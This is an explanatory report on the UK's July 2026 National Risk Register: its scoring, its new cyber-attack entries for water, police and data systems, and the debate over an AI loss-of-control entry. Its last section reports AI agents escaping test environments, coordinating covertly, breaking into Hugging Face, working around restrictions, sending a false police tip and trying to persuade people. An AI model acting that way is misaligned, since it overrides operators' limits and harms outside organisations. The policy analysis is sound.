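# The UK's 2026 National Risk Register and its warning about AI-enabled cyber attacks on critical infrastructure

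## What the National Risk Register is and what was published in July 2026

The National Risk Register (NRR) is the UK government's public list of the most serious emergencies the country could face. It covers pandemics, floods, power cuts, terrorism, cyber attacks and much else, and scores each emergency separately on how likely it is and how much harm it would do. The government first published a register in 2008 and released the current edition on 14 July 2026. New entries include cyber attacks on water infrastructure, police systems and data infrastructure. Ministers linked these to the spread of artificial intelligence (AI), which the government says lets attackers work faster and makes it easier for newcomers to carry out attacks.

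Much of the worry concerns critical national infrastructure (CNI), meaning the systems whose loss would seriously harm the country, such as water, power, communications and data centres. Many of these systems rely on operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Someone who gets into a water company's OT may be able to stop the pumps, whereas a breach of its billing system could expose customers' details.

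### From a classified assessment to a public list

Officials draw the register from the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). Government departments and local resilience forums work from the NSRA. The forums are partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies that plan for local emergencies. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, every risk has an owner, usually a department, which must estimate its likelihood and impact. Experts from industry, charities and universities then challenge the estimates. The Cabinet Office minister Angela Eagle told MPs in June 2026 that the assessment makes a lead department accountable for each risk (reproduced in Westminster Brief's *National Resilience Planning*, 2026).

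The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) was the first public register to use the structure and method of the classified NSRA. Officials committed to withholding information only for specific reasons, such as national security or commercial confidentiality. They still group risks that are too sensitive to plot individually and show only the average of their scores. In the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), for instance, "cyber attacks on infrastructure" is a single point on the chart, although the text has separate entries for attacks on gas, electricity, fuel supply and nuclear sites.

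The date a risk first appears in the register is a poor guide to when the government began to worry about it. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *Supplementary Written evidence* to a parliamentary committee, dated 27 April 2026, described a cyber attack on police systems as a risk then entering the NSRA and "not yet in the public version". It reached the public version eleven weeks later. Since the 2025 edition, officials have also updated the NSRA continuously, reassessing individual risks as evidence changes.

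The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is written for people who plan for emergencies as part of their work, including those in businesses and voluntary organisations. The government has a separate advice website for households, called Prepare. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from the Business Continuity Institute, a professional body for people who plan for disruption, reports that only slightly more than 40% of organisations consult national or industry risk registers when looking for emerging threats.

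### What the scores measure

Each entry describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The Cabinet Office's press release of 14 July, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), describes the register as a planning tool that is not intended as a prediction.

Officials build up the means to deal with consequences that many risks share, because a hospital without water needs tankers and bottled water whether the cause was a burst main or malicious software. They use a severe scenario to estimate how much they need. The likelihood score is the chance of that scenario happening at least once in the assessment period, so smaller attacks on a water company may be frequent even if a crippling one has a low score.

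The register scores only acute risks, which are discrete, time-limited events that need an emergency response, such as a flood or a cyber attack. Chronic risks are long-running pressures that do gradual harm and can worsen acute events. The register last included them in 2020. A separate document, the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), now covers 26 of them, including AI and climate change.

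The National Risk Register scores each acute risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact. The likelihood bands and impact labels here come from the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a short companion to the register, and the examples of harm come from the 2025 edition.

| Score | Likelihood in the period assessed | Impact | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
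|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions |

(The casualty bands overlap slightly in the original.) The two scores are independent. The government rates both a national power failure and a pandemic as catastrophic, for example, but considers the power failure much less likely.

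Each likelihood band covers chances roughly five times as high as the band below it. The top band starts at 25% because officials regard everything in the register as fairly unlikely. The wording can confuse readers because a 5–25% chance is "highly unlikely" in the standard vocabulary of Britain's intelligence analysts, but the UK Government labels the same band "High" when it discusses a pandemic in its guide. A cyber attack with a score of 4 is therefore highly unlikely in the analysts' language and near the top of the register's scale.

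The figures for deaths and costs also need careful reading, because they illustrate what a given level of harm looks like. Officials consider seven kinds of impact: human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, public behaviour and international relations. The most severe consequences drive the overall score, so a scenario can rate as moderate because it cuts off a service, even if nobody expects it to kill 41 people, the lower limit of the moderate band. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* explained the "moderate" rating of the new cyber entries as up to 200 deaths and up to 400 casualties. Those numbers are the band's upper limits, and they appear to come from the rating's definition rather than from a separate estimate for each attack.

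Officials estimate the likelihood of floods and accidents from data, modelling and expert analysis. The likelihood of an attack is harder to estimate because it depends on what somebody decides to do. Officials consider the attackers' intent, their capability and the target's vulnerability, then express their judgement as a percentage. If AI makes attackers more capable, this would most obviously affect the capability estimate.

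Officials also assess malicious risks over two years and all other risks over five, reasoning that malicious threats can change much more quickly. They treat the resulting percentages as comparable and plot them on one chart, which makes attacks look a little less likely relative to natural hazards than they are. If the danger is steady from year to year, a 5–25% chance over two years is about 2.5–13% a year, while the same chance over five years is about 1–6% a year. A cyber attack with the same percentage in the register as a flood is therefore about two and a half times as likely in any given year.

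### What the government announced on 14 July

The new register accompanied an annual statement on national resilience that Darren Jones, the Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, made to Parliament in writing. In the statement, published in Parliament's official record (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2026), Jones says the register lists 95 risks and summarises all but the most sensitive classified ones. AI is a small part of the statement, appearing between energy prices and record summer temperatures. Jones welcomes its "huge opportunities" but warns that criminals could weaponise it, including by attacking businesses and critical infrastructure in new ways.

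On the same day, the government published progress reports on its resilience and biological security plans and asked for views on the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the main law on emergency planning. It promised to run a public awareness campaign later in the year and, in 2027, the largest home defence exercise in several decades.

Between them, the press release and the guide name these additions to the register:

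- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
- a cyber attack on data infrastructure
- disruption of data infrastructure from other causes
- a cyber attack on police systems
- "digital resilience failure", a widespread technology breakdown of the kind that followed the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024
- interference in the democratic process
- significant disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the national gas transmission network

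The government removed one entry, on the disruption of Russian gas supplies, because the UK now relies less on Russian gas. It also raised the impact score to catastrophic for an existing risk, the failure of water infrastructure or loss of drinking water, because officials concluded that such a failure would affect essential services much more severely than they had previously thought. That entry covers failure in general, while a cyber attack on water infrastructure has a separate entry with its own scenario.

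### Seven new risks or eight

The Cabinet Office said the register had seven new risks, but there are eight. Neither official document lists them all. The press release names five, including police systems, and the guide names the seven others without police systems. The police entry is certainly in the register, since Infosecurity Magazine summarised its scenario and the BCI listed it among the new risks.

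An outdated total probably explains the mismatch. In the introduction to the 2025 edition, the UK Government gave the number of risks as 89. Removing Russian gas and adding seven risks gives 95, which matches the July statement. But the 2025 contents pages list only 88 risks. The 2023 contents pages list 89, including a malicious attack on chemicals infrastructure that is missing from the 2025 list. Officials seem to have dropped that entry without updating the total in the introduction. The correct total of 88, minus one and plus eight, also gives 95.

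The comparison is valid only if both editions count in the same way, and they appear to. The UK Government divides the 95 into 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. In its chart, some scenarios share a number and have different letters, such as coastal, river and surface-water flooding (53a, 53b and 53c). Thirteen lettered scenarios share five numbers, so there are eight more scenarios than numbers. The 2025 contents pages also list every lettered scenario separately.

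Eight is therefore the better count. The press release may be based on the outdated figure of 89, or it may count the two data infrastructure entries as one. The published documents do not show which explanation is correct, and the discrepancy does not affect the risks themselves.

### AI in the announcement, and the campaign that followed

AI is not itself one of the eight additions. The Cabinet Office led its press release with interference in democracy, in both the headline and the text, and mentioned AI as background to the new cyber entries. The guide states more specifically that AI can automate the launching of cyber attacks, which makes them faster and more efficient and lowers the barrier to entry. Attacks would naturally become more frequent if more people could mount them, but that is an inference from the guide's claim. In April, police chiefs had similarly blamed the growing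 danger to their systems on AI-enhanced methods of attack, geopolitical instability and easier access to hacking tools.

AI had already appeared in the government's risk documents before July. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament on 25 February, the minister Dan Jarvis (2026) pointed out that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk. July's change was to the list of targets that an attacker might hit, with or without AI.

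When ministers published the register in July 2026, they also promised a public campaign "later this year". Keir Starmer was still prime minister. Hansard's *Parliamentary Debates* (2026) records that MPs in the Commons the next day discussed the incoming prime minister and Andy Burnham's plans for government. The campaign, called Be Ready, began under a new prime minister on 22 October 2026, a hundred days after the register came out. It asks households to be able to manage for three days.

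## What the register says could happen to water, police and data systems

Five of the new entries in the National Risk Register (NRR) concern digital systems. Three cover attacks on a water company, the police and a shared data centre. The other two, which can happen without an attacker, are the disruption of data infrastructure from other causes and "digital resilience failure", a widespread technology breakdown.

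Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the register gives all three attacks a 5–25% chance over two years and a moderate impact. The risk chart in the UK Government's guide shows "a wide variety of cyber attacks" as a single point, number 11, whose position matches those scores. Officials plot only an average for sensitive risks that they group together, so the scores probably describe cyber attacks on infrastructure as a whole. They are weak evidence that an attack on the police would do about as much harm as an attack on a water company.

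### Water: losing sight and control of the plant

In the water entry, an attacker gets into a company's operational technology (OT) and deploys destructive malware, which damages the systems it reaches. The company first loses the ability to monitor and control its plant, though the pumps and pipes may be intact.

The Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Drinking Water 2025* lists the equipment that OT runs, including the pumps that move water, the pumps that add treatment chemicals, the valves, and the systems that shut a works down automatically to protect water quality. Most of this equipment runs automatically. In a reservoir that supplies a town, for example, a sensor measures the water level. A controller, a small, rugged computer near the equipment, compares the reading with the level the company wants and starts a pump if the water is too low. Chemical treatment works in much the same way.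 A sensor measures the chlorine in the water, and a controller adjusts the dosing pump.

The readings also go to a control room, which may be miles away. Staff there watch many sites on screens and can start a pump or close a valve themselves. SCADA, short for supervisory control and data acquisition, is the system that links the sites to the control room.

If the control room's screens freeze but the controllers keep working, the pumps carry on and customers may notice nothing, but staff would not know if a reservoir was emptying or a pump had failed. If the malware also disables the controllers, the pumps and valves stop responding to the water level and to the control room, and the company has to send people out to read gauges and work the equipment by hand. After an attack, one US water system temporarily halted pumping at one station and operated manually, according to the US congressional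 watchdog GAO.

Manual working and the water already in the reservoirs can keep supplies going for a while. But a company that normally runs its sites remotely is unlikely to have enough staff to operate every pump by hand for weeks. It may also struggle to show that the water is safe, because some of the sensors that confirm treatment is working belong to the same OT. The company could then need laboratory tests before telling people they can drink the water in its pipes. The scenario also covers wastewater, and sewage can back up or overflow when pumps stop.

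Officials describe major disruption for a large population, with possible deaths and harm to physical and mental health. They expect recovery to take several months. Much of that time would probably go on rebuilding, because engineers cannot safely restart a controller that malware may have altered. They have to clean or replace it, reload its settings and test it with the real equipment, then do the same at the next site.

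According to the government's guide, schools, hospitals and care homes would struggle during a long water outage, whatever the cause, though deliveries by tanker or in bottles might keep them open. An outage that affected hundreds of thousands of customers, or lasted for weeks or months, could overwhelm the standard response. Officials might then consider moving people to areas that still had water.

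The cyber scenario seems to come close to this, yet its impact score is two levels below that of a general failure of water infrastructure, which officials rate as catastrophic. Averaging may explain part of the gap. The scenarios may also differ in how much water people lose, since a company could spend months repairing its control systems while running a reduced supply by hand.

### What has happened at UK water companies

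Officials say they added the water entry to reflect lessons from reported attacks on the sector. The best-documented British case is the attack on South Staffordshire Water, which the ICO, the data protection regulator, describes in *Fine of nearly £1m issued against South Staffordshire Plc* (2026).

In September 2020 somebody at the company opened a scam email attachment, which let the attacker install malicious software. Nobody noticed the software for 20 months. In May 2022 the attacker moved through the network and gained the highest level of access. The company discovered the breach that July only because its computers were performing badly. Eleven days after the investigation began, it found a ransom note that the attacker had tried and failed to send to staff.

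Personal information about 633,887 people ended up on the dark web, a part of the internet that ordinary search engines do not reach. The customer data included bank account numbers and, for a small percentage, information that could reveal a disability. The ICO found that the company monitored only 5% of its IT environment and that some devices still ran Windows Server 2003. It fined the company and its parent £963,900, after a 40% reduction for admitting liability early.

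The attacker therefore had access to a water company's systems for almost two years and did a great deal of damage to its customers' privacy. But The Record's *Hackers are attacking Britain’s drinking water suppliers* notes that the attack was on office IT, and that cyber attacks on water suppliers disrupting the supply itself are extremely rare.

The Record also obtained figures from the Drinking Water Inspectorate under freedom of information law. Between 1 January 2024 and 20 October 2025, the inspectorate received 15 reports from suppliers under the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations, which cover the security of essential services. Ten were about operational problems with no cyber element. The other five were about cyber incidents involving systems outside the scope of the regulations, and none of these incidents affected the safe supply of drinking water.

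Five was a record for any two-year period, but reporting practices make the trend hard to interpret. In a reply to an earlier information request, Defra, the environment department, attributed a higher count in 2022 to the inspectorate's wider reporting criteria. That year, the inspectorate began expecting companies to report incidents that posed a security risk even if they had no significant direct impact. Defra also disclosed that the inspectorate had served a penalty notice over one incident that year, but didn't name the company.

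The count could also be too low. At the time of The Record's article, companies were legally required to report a cyber incident only if it disrupted an essential service, so they did not have to report an intruder who got in and waited. The Record gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign in which intruders established themselves in infrastructure ahead of any attack. The absence of disruption is good evidence that nobody has yet carried out the register's scenario in Britain, but much weaker evidence of how many intruders have been in a position to try.

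The closest example to the register's scenario happened in Ireland in December 2023. A pro-Iran group was attacking an Israeli make of industrial controller wherever it could find one, because of where the equipment came from. The attack left people in a remote area on the west coast without water for several days. The register's scenario is on a far larger scale and lasts for months.

### Police: disconnecting to contain the damage

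The National Police Chiefs' Council described the register's police scenario in evidence to Parliament in April 2026. In it, malware or ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays, spreads through national and local police systems and quickly affects every UK force, or enough forces in one region to be critical. Forces then withdraw from their core systems to stop it spreading further, and this withdrawal causes much of the immediate disruption.

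Officers then have to work without much of the information they normally use. For example, a dispatcher sending a patrol to an address may be unable to check whether a person there has a history of violence, which puts officers and the public at greater risk. The police chiefs also expect damage to investigations and prosecutions, and less effective frontline policing. They do not list a loss of 999 calls as a consequence. Severe disruption lasts several days, and the service may remain degraded for months while specialists rebuild and secure the systems.

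A cyber attack on the police could also make other emergencies worse. The chiefs describe their officers as the fallback for health, social care and fire services, so demand for the police can jump when one of those services is struggling. They also say that policing depends on fuel, energy, telecommunications and mapping services. A force could therefore face extra work from a failure elsewhere just as it lost some of its own tools.

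The police chiefs named AI-enhanced methods of attack among the causes of the rising risk. They said that attackers might target the police directly or through outside suppliers, and that police data is among the most sought-after on the dark web. Their judgement is useful because they see incidents that the public does not, but their evidence includes no example of an AI-enabled attack on a force and no estimate of how much of the rise is due to AI rather than the other causes.

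### What has happened to police forces and their suppliers

A small-scale version of the scenario occurred in June 2019, when ransomware hit Eurofins Scientific, whose subsidiary was one of the main forensic laboratories serving UK police. The police suspended all submissions to the laboratory. According to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *NPCC Forensics Portfolio approves return of Eurofins to marketplace after cyber-attack* (2019), they needed to establish that nobody had manipulated their data and that it would be secure in future. A prosecution can fail if the defence can plausibly argue that somebody altered the evidence, so the police had reason to stop using the laboratory even where its machines still worked.

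The suspension lasted for weeks. Forces had to limit how many samples they sent to other laboratories, and the backlog reached 20,000, including blood and DNA, as the BBC's *Eurofins Scientific* reported. About 15,000 were still waiting in mid-August, when the police chiefs announced the company's return and warned of delays to investigations and court cases. An attack on a single supplier caused this disruption while the police's own core systems were still running.

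Other attacks on suppliers have exposed information about the police themselves. In 2023 ransomware hit Digital ID, a Stockport company that made identity cards. Greater Manchester Police warned more than 12,500 officers and staff that the attackers might have their personal information, and the Metropolitan Police also suffered a breach, according to Computer Weekly's *Manchester police data breach a classic supply chain incident*.

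Two more incidents followed soon after the new register came out. On 26 July 2026 staff at the Police National Legal Database, which West Yorkshire Police manages, identified a breach. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK’s Police National Legal Database Reveals Data Breach* reports that the database holds details of officers from all 43 forces in England and Wales, as well as prosecutors and court staff. Attackers published names, employers and work email addresses. The extortion group ExfilSquad claimed responsibility and said it had 135,000 records. The database's staff said it held no confidential information about victims, witnesses or offenders, and they found no evidence that the attackers had obtained passwords.

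Then, on 14 September, Dyfed-Powys Police in Wales discovered an attack on its systems. Mansfield (2026) reported in *Police force investigates following cyber incident* that the attack disrupted some non-emergency systems and temporarily cut off online and email contact. Eleven days later, the force had found no evidence that the attackers had reached the public's data but was still checking whether they had reached staff data, according to Peters (2026) in *Dyfed-Powys Police hit by cyber attack, staff data still being checked*.

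The police inspectorate for England and Wales published a wider review on 27 October 2026. Martin (2026), in *Hackers repeatedly breached suppliers holding UK police data, watchdog finds*, reports that attackers had compromised several suppliers holding police information since 2021. The inspectorate did not say how many attacks there were, which suppliers they affected or whether the attackers stole data. It did report that the Police Digital Service, which supports forces' technology, recorded 252 cyber security incidents and 796 near misses in the first three months of 2026. The incidents include accidental disclosures by police staff as well as malware and attempted unauthorised access, so the total is a poor measure of how many attacks the police face.

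When somebody asked for the number of malicious breaches in each year from 2020 to 2026, Greater Manchester Police (2026) refused to confirm or deny that it held the information. It argued that attackers would learn from a confirmation that they had succeeded, and might learn from a denial that nobody had noticed them. That is a reasonable concern, but the refusal leaves the public unable to judge whether breaches are becoming more common.

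A nationwide withdrawal from core police systems would be much harder to hide than a breach at one force. The known incidents were far less severe. Each involved one force, one supplier or one shared database, and most exposed information without stopping police work. The attacks on Eurofins and South Staffordshire Water began in 2019 and 2020, before the current generation of AI tools, so attackers could do serious harm to these sectors without those tools.

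### Data: one building, many customers

The target in the data entry is one or more colocation data centres, where many organisations rent space, power and cooling for their own computers. SCL's *Data centres* describes the danger as concentration risk, because one successful attack on a shared facility can affect every organisation that relies on it. A company with good security may still lose its service because of a weakness in the building.

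Officials describe a sophisticated attack that interrupts the data centre's services and copies information out of it, which could include customers' details, intellectual property and operational information. The effect on the public would depend on who rents space there. If the tenants included a bank and a hospital, people might have trouble making payments and doctors might be unable to open records, even though the attackers had never touched either organisation's own premises.

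The entry says disaster recovery, or getting services running again, takes from several days to several weeks, while restoring the information could take years. An organisation with a recent backup elsewhere can restart fairly quickly, but one that has lost its only good copy may have to piece records together from paper, emails and other people's files. Neither process undoes the theft of documents.

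A separate new entry covers the disruption of data infrastructure by causes other than a cyber attack. Officials give it the same 5–25% likelihood band as the attack but a higher impact score, significant instead of moderate. The scores don't show that an accident at a data centre would be worse than an attack, because the guide describes the non-cyber scenario as a national disruption, while the attack may involve a single site and its score is probably an average that includes many other targets.

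### Digital resilience failure: a breakdown without an attacker

Officials based "digital resilience failure" on lessons from the global IT outage of July 2024. On 19 July CrowdStrike, a US security company, sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers. The computers crashed, and many could not restart properly. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

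The outage caused so much trouble because CrowdStrike sells mainly to large organisations, including airlines, banks, broadcasters and health services. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and many GP surgeries in England lost access to appointments and patient records. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then many computers could no longer start up and download a correction, and technicians had to repair a large number of them by hand. Six days after the outage began, the company said more than 97% of the affected systems were back online.

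The register's scenario goes much further than what happened in 2024. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it includes a shutdown of communications, emergency services, transport, border control, financial systems and broadcasting, as well as widespread failures of smartphones and other smart devices. Most communications networks kept working in 2024. They matter most for recovery because technicians use them to find out what has broken and to coordinate repairs.

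The magazine scores the likelihood at anywhere from 1% to more than 25%, and the impact from moderate to catastrophic. The guide's chart shows a single point, with a likelihood of 5–25% and a significant impact. Each of the magazine's ranges extends exactly one band either side of that point, so the point is probably the officials' central estimate and the ranges their uncertainty about it. The guide groups this entry with accidents and system failures, which officials assess over five years, instead of the two years used for attacks. It is therefore less likely in any given year than the three attacks in the same band.

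In the guide, officials discuss this entry under the heading of technology and AI, arguing that advances in both have left the country reliant on vulnerable systems. Their concern here is that people and organisations depend on more technology, including AI, and lose more when it stops, whereas for water, police and data centres it is that AI helps the attacker.

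## Two views of where AI belongs in the register

In the register's new cyber attack entries, a person or group attacks a British organisation, possibly with help from AI. Some MPs, peers and researchers also worry about loss of control, in which AI systems cause damage by acting against their operators' intentions and nobody can readily stop or correct them. The government puts AI among the long-running pressures that make emergencies worse. The opposing view is that a loss of control would be an emergency in its own right and should have its own entry.

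### The government's case

Officials class AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. They reason that emergency services respond to floods and heatwaves, which climate change makes more likely. The register therefore has entries for these events, and officials take the climate into account when they assess them. In the same way, emergency planners would respond to a water company that had lost control of its pumps, and AI would affect how often that happened and how bad it was.

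The UK Government published its *Chronic risks analysis* on 8 July 2025. None of its 26 risks has a score, because officials thought probability estimates worked less well for systemic pressures with no clear end. Instead, they gathered research, ran workshops on possible futures and mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another.

In its four pages on AI, the UK Government covers biased decisions, job losses, disinformation and fraud, and warns that AI may increase the risk of cyber attacks and let new groups attempt them. A diagram of example connections links AI to two acute risks that both have a human attacker: cyber attacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The chapter does not mention loss of control, although its definition of the risk includes AI advancing faster than safety measures. Elsewhere in the analysis, officials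 suggest that businesses discuss a scenario in which AI-designed ransomware makes attacks more frequent and severe, and firms try to hire more security staff but too few people have the skills.

According to the UK Government's guide, whenever officials update the register or the classified assessment behind it, each risk owner must provide evidence of how chronic risks such as AI interact with acute events and make them worse. For example, the owner of the water entry might find that AI lets more groups attempt an attack, which would raise the likelihood, or lets one group hit several companies at once, which would raise the impact.

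Treating AI within each risk has an advantage over a single AI entry, because every department that owns a risk has to think about AI. But outsiders cannot easily judge how well the departments do this, because the published scores give one likelihood for each scenario and do not show how much of it is due to AI.

The government also argues that officials prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, so their existing stockpiles and expert teams would still be useful if an AI system caused the damage.

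Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, defended this way of planning to the Lords National Resilience Committee on 9 July 2026 (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). In his experience, businesses that hear about a specific threat tend to decide that it probably won't happen to them. If he tells them instead that they must keep their service running, they think about resilience. Pauline Neville-Jones, a former security minister giving evidence alongside him, replied that people need a reason to act.

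In 2021, a parliamentary inquiry was already urging the government to move from forecasting separate risks towards general preparedness, DIGIT reported. AI may strengthen the case for this. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) suggests that damaging AI incidents could become persistent as organisations adopt agents, AI systems that can act on their own. If nobody can predict which system will fail next, spare capacity and manual fallbacks may be a better investment than a detailed plan for one kind of failure.

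### The request for a loss-of-control entry

In February 2026, Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, submitted a written question asking Jarvis, the Cabinet Office minister, whether the next edition of the register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios.

Jarvis replied that the government kept all the register's risks under review and already treated AI as a chronic risk. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had a separate AI risk register that included loss-of-control scenarios. He gave no details of the scenarios and did not say who would respond if one occurred. The next edition of the National Risk Register came out in July, and none of the additions the government announced covered loss of control.

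A second question, tabled on the same day as Mohamed's, asked how the government coordinated departments' preparations for loss of control. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, answered on 5 March. Narayan described research at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, and a fund of up to £27 million for work on making AI systems follow their operators' goals. That research could make a loss of control less likely, but Narayan did not mention a plan for responding if one occurred.

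Much of the argument for an AI entry in the register comes from people who were asking for something broader. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said in a speech that the security services should think about future AI systems that might evade human control. He added that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", and that AI might never "mean" any harm but could still cause it. The House of Lords Library quoted the speech in its briefing for a debate on 8 January 2026 secured by the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax. Fairfax feared that there might be only about five years to act, according to the record on Parallel Parliament (2026).

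The main reason for a separate entry, as McCallum's remark about meaning harm suggests, is that officials estimate the likelihood of an attack partly from what the attackers intend, and a loss of control may involve no attacker. It may also surprise the company running the AI system.

The Library's briefing describes two ways people could lose control of AI systems. In the passive version, people gradually stop supervising the systems properly because the systems work too fast to follow, because people trust them too much, or because people fear falling behind competitors that are automating. In the active version, an AI system undermines human control, either because somebody designed it to or because it is pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

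The passive version closely fits the government's idea of a chronic risk. The active version could produce a sudden event that needs an emergency response, which is how officials define an acute risk. Jarvis's answer does not cover this possibility. Climate change is also a chronic risk, yet the register has an entry for heatwaves. The chronic label explains why there is no entry for AI in general, but it is not a reason to leave out a sudden emergency that AI might cause. Officials themselves described AI's risks as "spanning chronic and acute" when AI first appeared in the register in 2023, Tech Monitor reported.

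Research organisations have concentrated on what the government should be able to do in such an emergency. The government commissioned one study from RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). It recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, and that developers have procedures for raising the alarm and containing a system quickly.

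The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, went further in September 2025. Whittaker summarises its proposals in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. The Centre argued that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis and that companies' voluntary commitments were "imperfect and fragile". It wanted regular tests of the country's readiness that included leading AI companies, and emergency powers to direct those companies and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. In an earlier commentary on the 2023 register, which had dropped chronic risks, the Centre warned that the government needed to assess those risks promptly and include the extreme ones. The *Chronic risks analysis* appeared almost two years after that register.

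The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry into AI safety in October 2026 and published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. The report identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of a duty to report incidents and of a power to halt the use of a dangerous model. A missing register entry is not one of the ten. Support for action on loss of control is therefore much broader than support for Mohamed's particular request.

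Other MPs have tried to use the register to get a subject taken seriously. *Calling for changes to the national risk register* (Berry, 2026) includes a letter from four MPs asking for entries on risks from the UK's lack of "digital sovereignty", broadly its dependence on technology that others control. None of the July additions has that name. Officials can reasonably ask what a new entry would add, because the register would soon be too long to plan from if they accepted every such request.

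### What AI agents did in 2026

When Jarvis answered Mohamed in February, people could still treat loss of control as mostly theoretical. A few weeks earlier, the Lords Library had written that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control. Events that summer made that judgement look out of date.

In July, during an OpenAI evaluation of its agents' hacking skills, the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation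 calculated their scores.

Anthropic reported on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

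In one of these cases, in July, a version of Claude sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) and The Business Times's *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (2026).

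The government had already responded to the summer's events on 7 September, when Narayan (2026), by then the minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself. Narayan said agents had got round technical controls, reached real systems they were not supposed to reach and, in some cases, tried to persuade people to do things for them. AISI stopped the relevant work, investigated its own incident and published the results.

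Narayan also gave reasons not to overinterpret these events. All of them happened during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. Developers misconfigured some of the test environments and set some tasks that the agents could not complete as instructed. They told some models that they were in a simulation, and those models kept acting as if they were in one after reaching the real internet. Standard security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents.

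That supports the government's view, since it suggests that applying ordinary security properly would fix the problem. But Narayan told Parliament in the same statement that the affected organisations had all met their countries' cyber security standards. Together, the two points suggest that the important safeguards were missing at the organisations running the agents. If so, a British water company could do everything its regulators asked and still be at risk because a developer abroad had set up a test badly.

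On the usual definition, the incidents only partly count as loss of control. The agents acted against their operators' intentions, but people could stop them once they noticed, though noticing could take a long time. In one case hundreds of agents coordinated for several days, and the false police tip went undetected or unreported for two months. None of these accounts describes an interruption to an essential service. They show that AI agents can attack real organisations without a hostile person directing them, but they are weak evidence of how much harm a more serious case would do.

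Ministers' language has since become more urgent. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and might soon improve itself without human direction. Self (2026) reported in *Burnham* that the prime minister wanted countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. His warning makes it harder to argue that the possibility is too remote for emergency planners to consider.

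### Whether existing entries already cover the consequences

If an AI agent escaped from a test, got into a British water company's operational technology and stopped the pumps, planners who had prepared for the register's scenario of a cyber attack on water infrastructure would have most of what they needed, including tankers and procedures for running the plant by hand.

Other entries cover much of the rest, since "digital resilience failure" and the non-cyber disruption of data infrastructure can both happen without an attacker. The government's argument therefore holds up well for the public's immediate needs, and an extra entry would probably add little.

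It is less convincing on likelihood. If an AI system breaks into a water company without anyone telling it to, the incident is not clearly an attack or an accident. The owners of the cyber attack and accident entries could both reasonably leave it out, the first because there is no attacker and the second because it looks like an attack. If officials treated it as an accident, they would assess its likelihood over five years instead of the two they use for attacks, even though AI is changing quickly. AISI found in May that the length of the cyber tasks AI models could reliably complete had been doubling every five months.

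The rule that risk owners must consider AI ought to prevent this kind of omission, but it directs them to the *Chronic risks analysis*, whose AI chapter does not cover loss of control. The government plans to publish a new analysis before the end of this Parliament, which could run until 2029. Officials can update the classified assessment much sooner. DSIT's scenarios could also fill the gap if risk owners use them, but Jarvis did not say whether they do.

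Planning for common consequences also has limits once an incident is under way. Tankers help people who have no water, but somebody still has to deal with the cause. If AI agents on another company's computers were breaking into one organisation after another, disconnecting the first victim would not protect the next. Officials would have to realise that several incidents had the same source, find out which company was running the agents, and get that company, which might well be in the United States, to shut them down.

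The register already has separate entries for emergencies that need their own response. A pandemic fills hospitals, as other disasters can, but it also requires vaccines and tests that would be no use in a flood. A loss of control over AI would likewise need mostly the same practical help as other emergencies, plus a small but important part that nobody would otherwise prepare.

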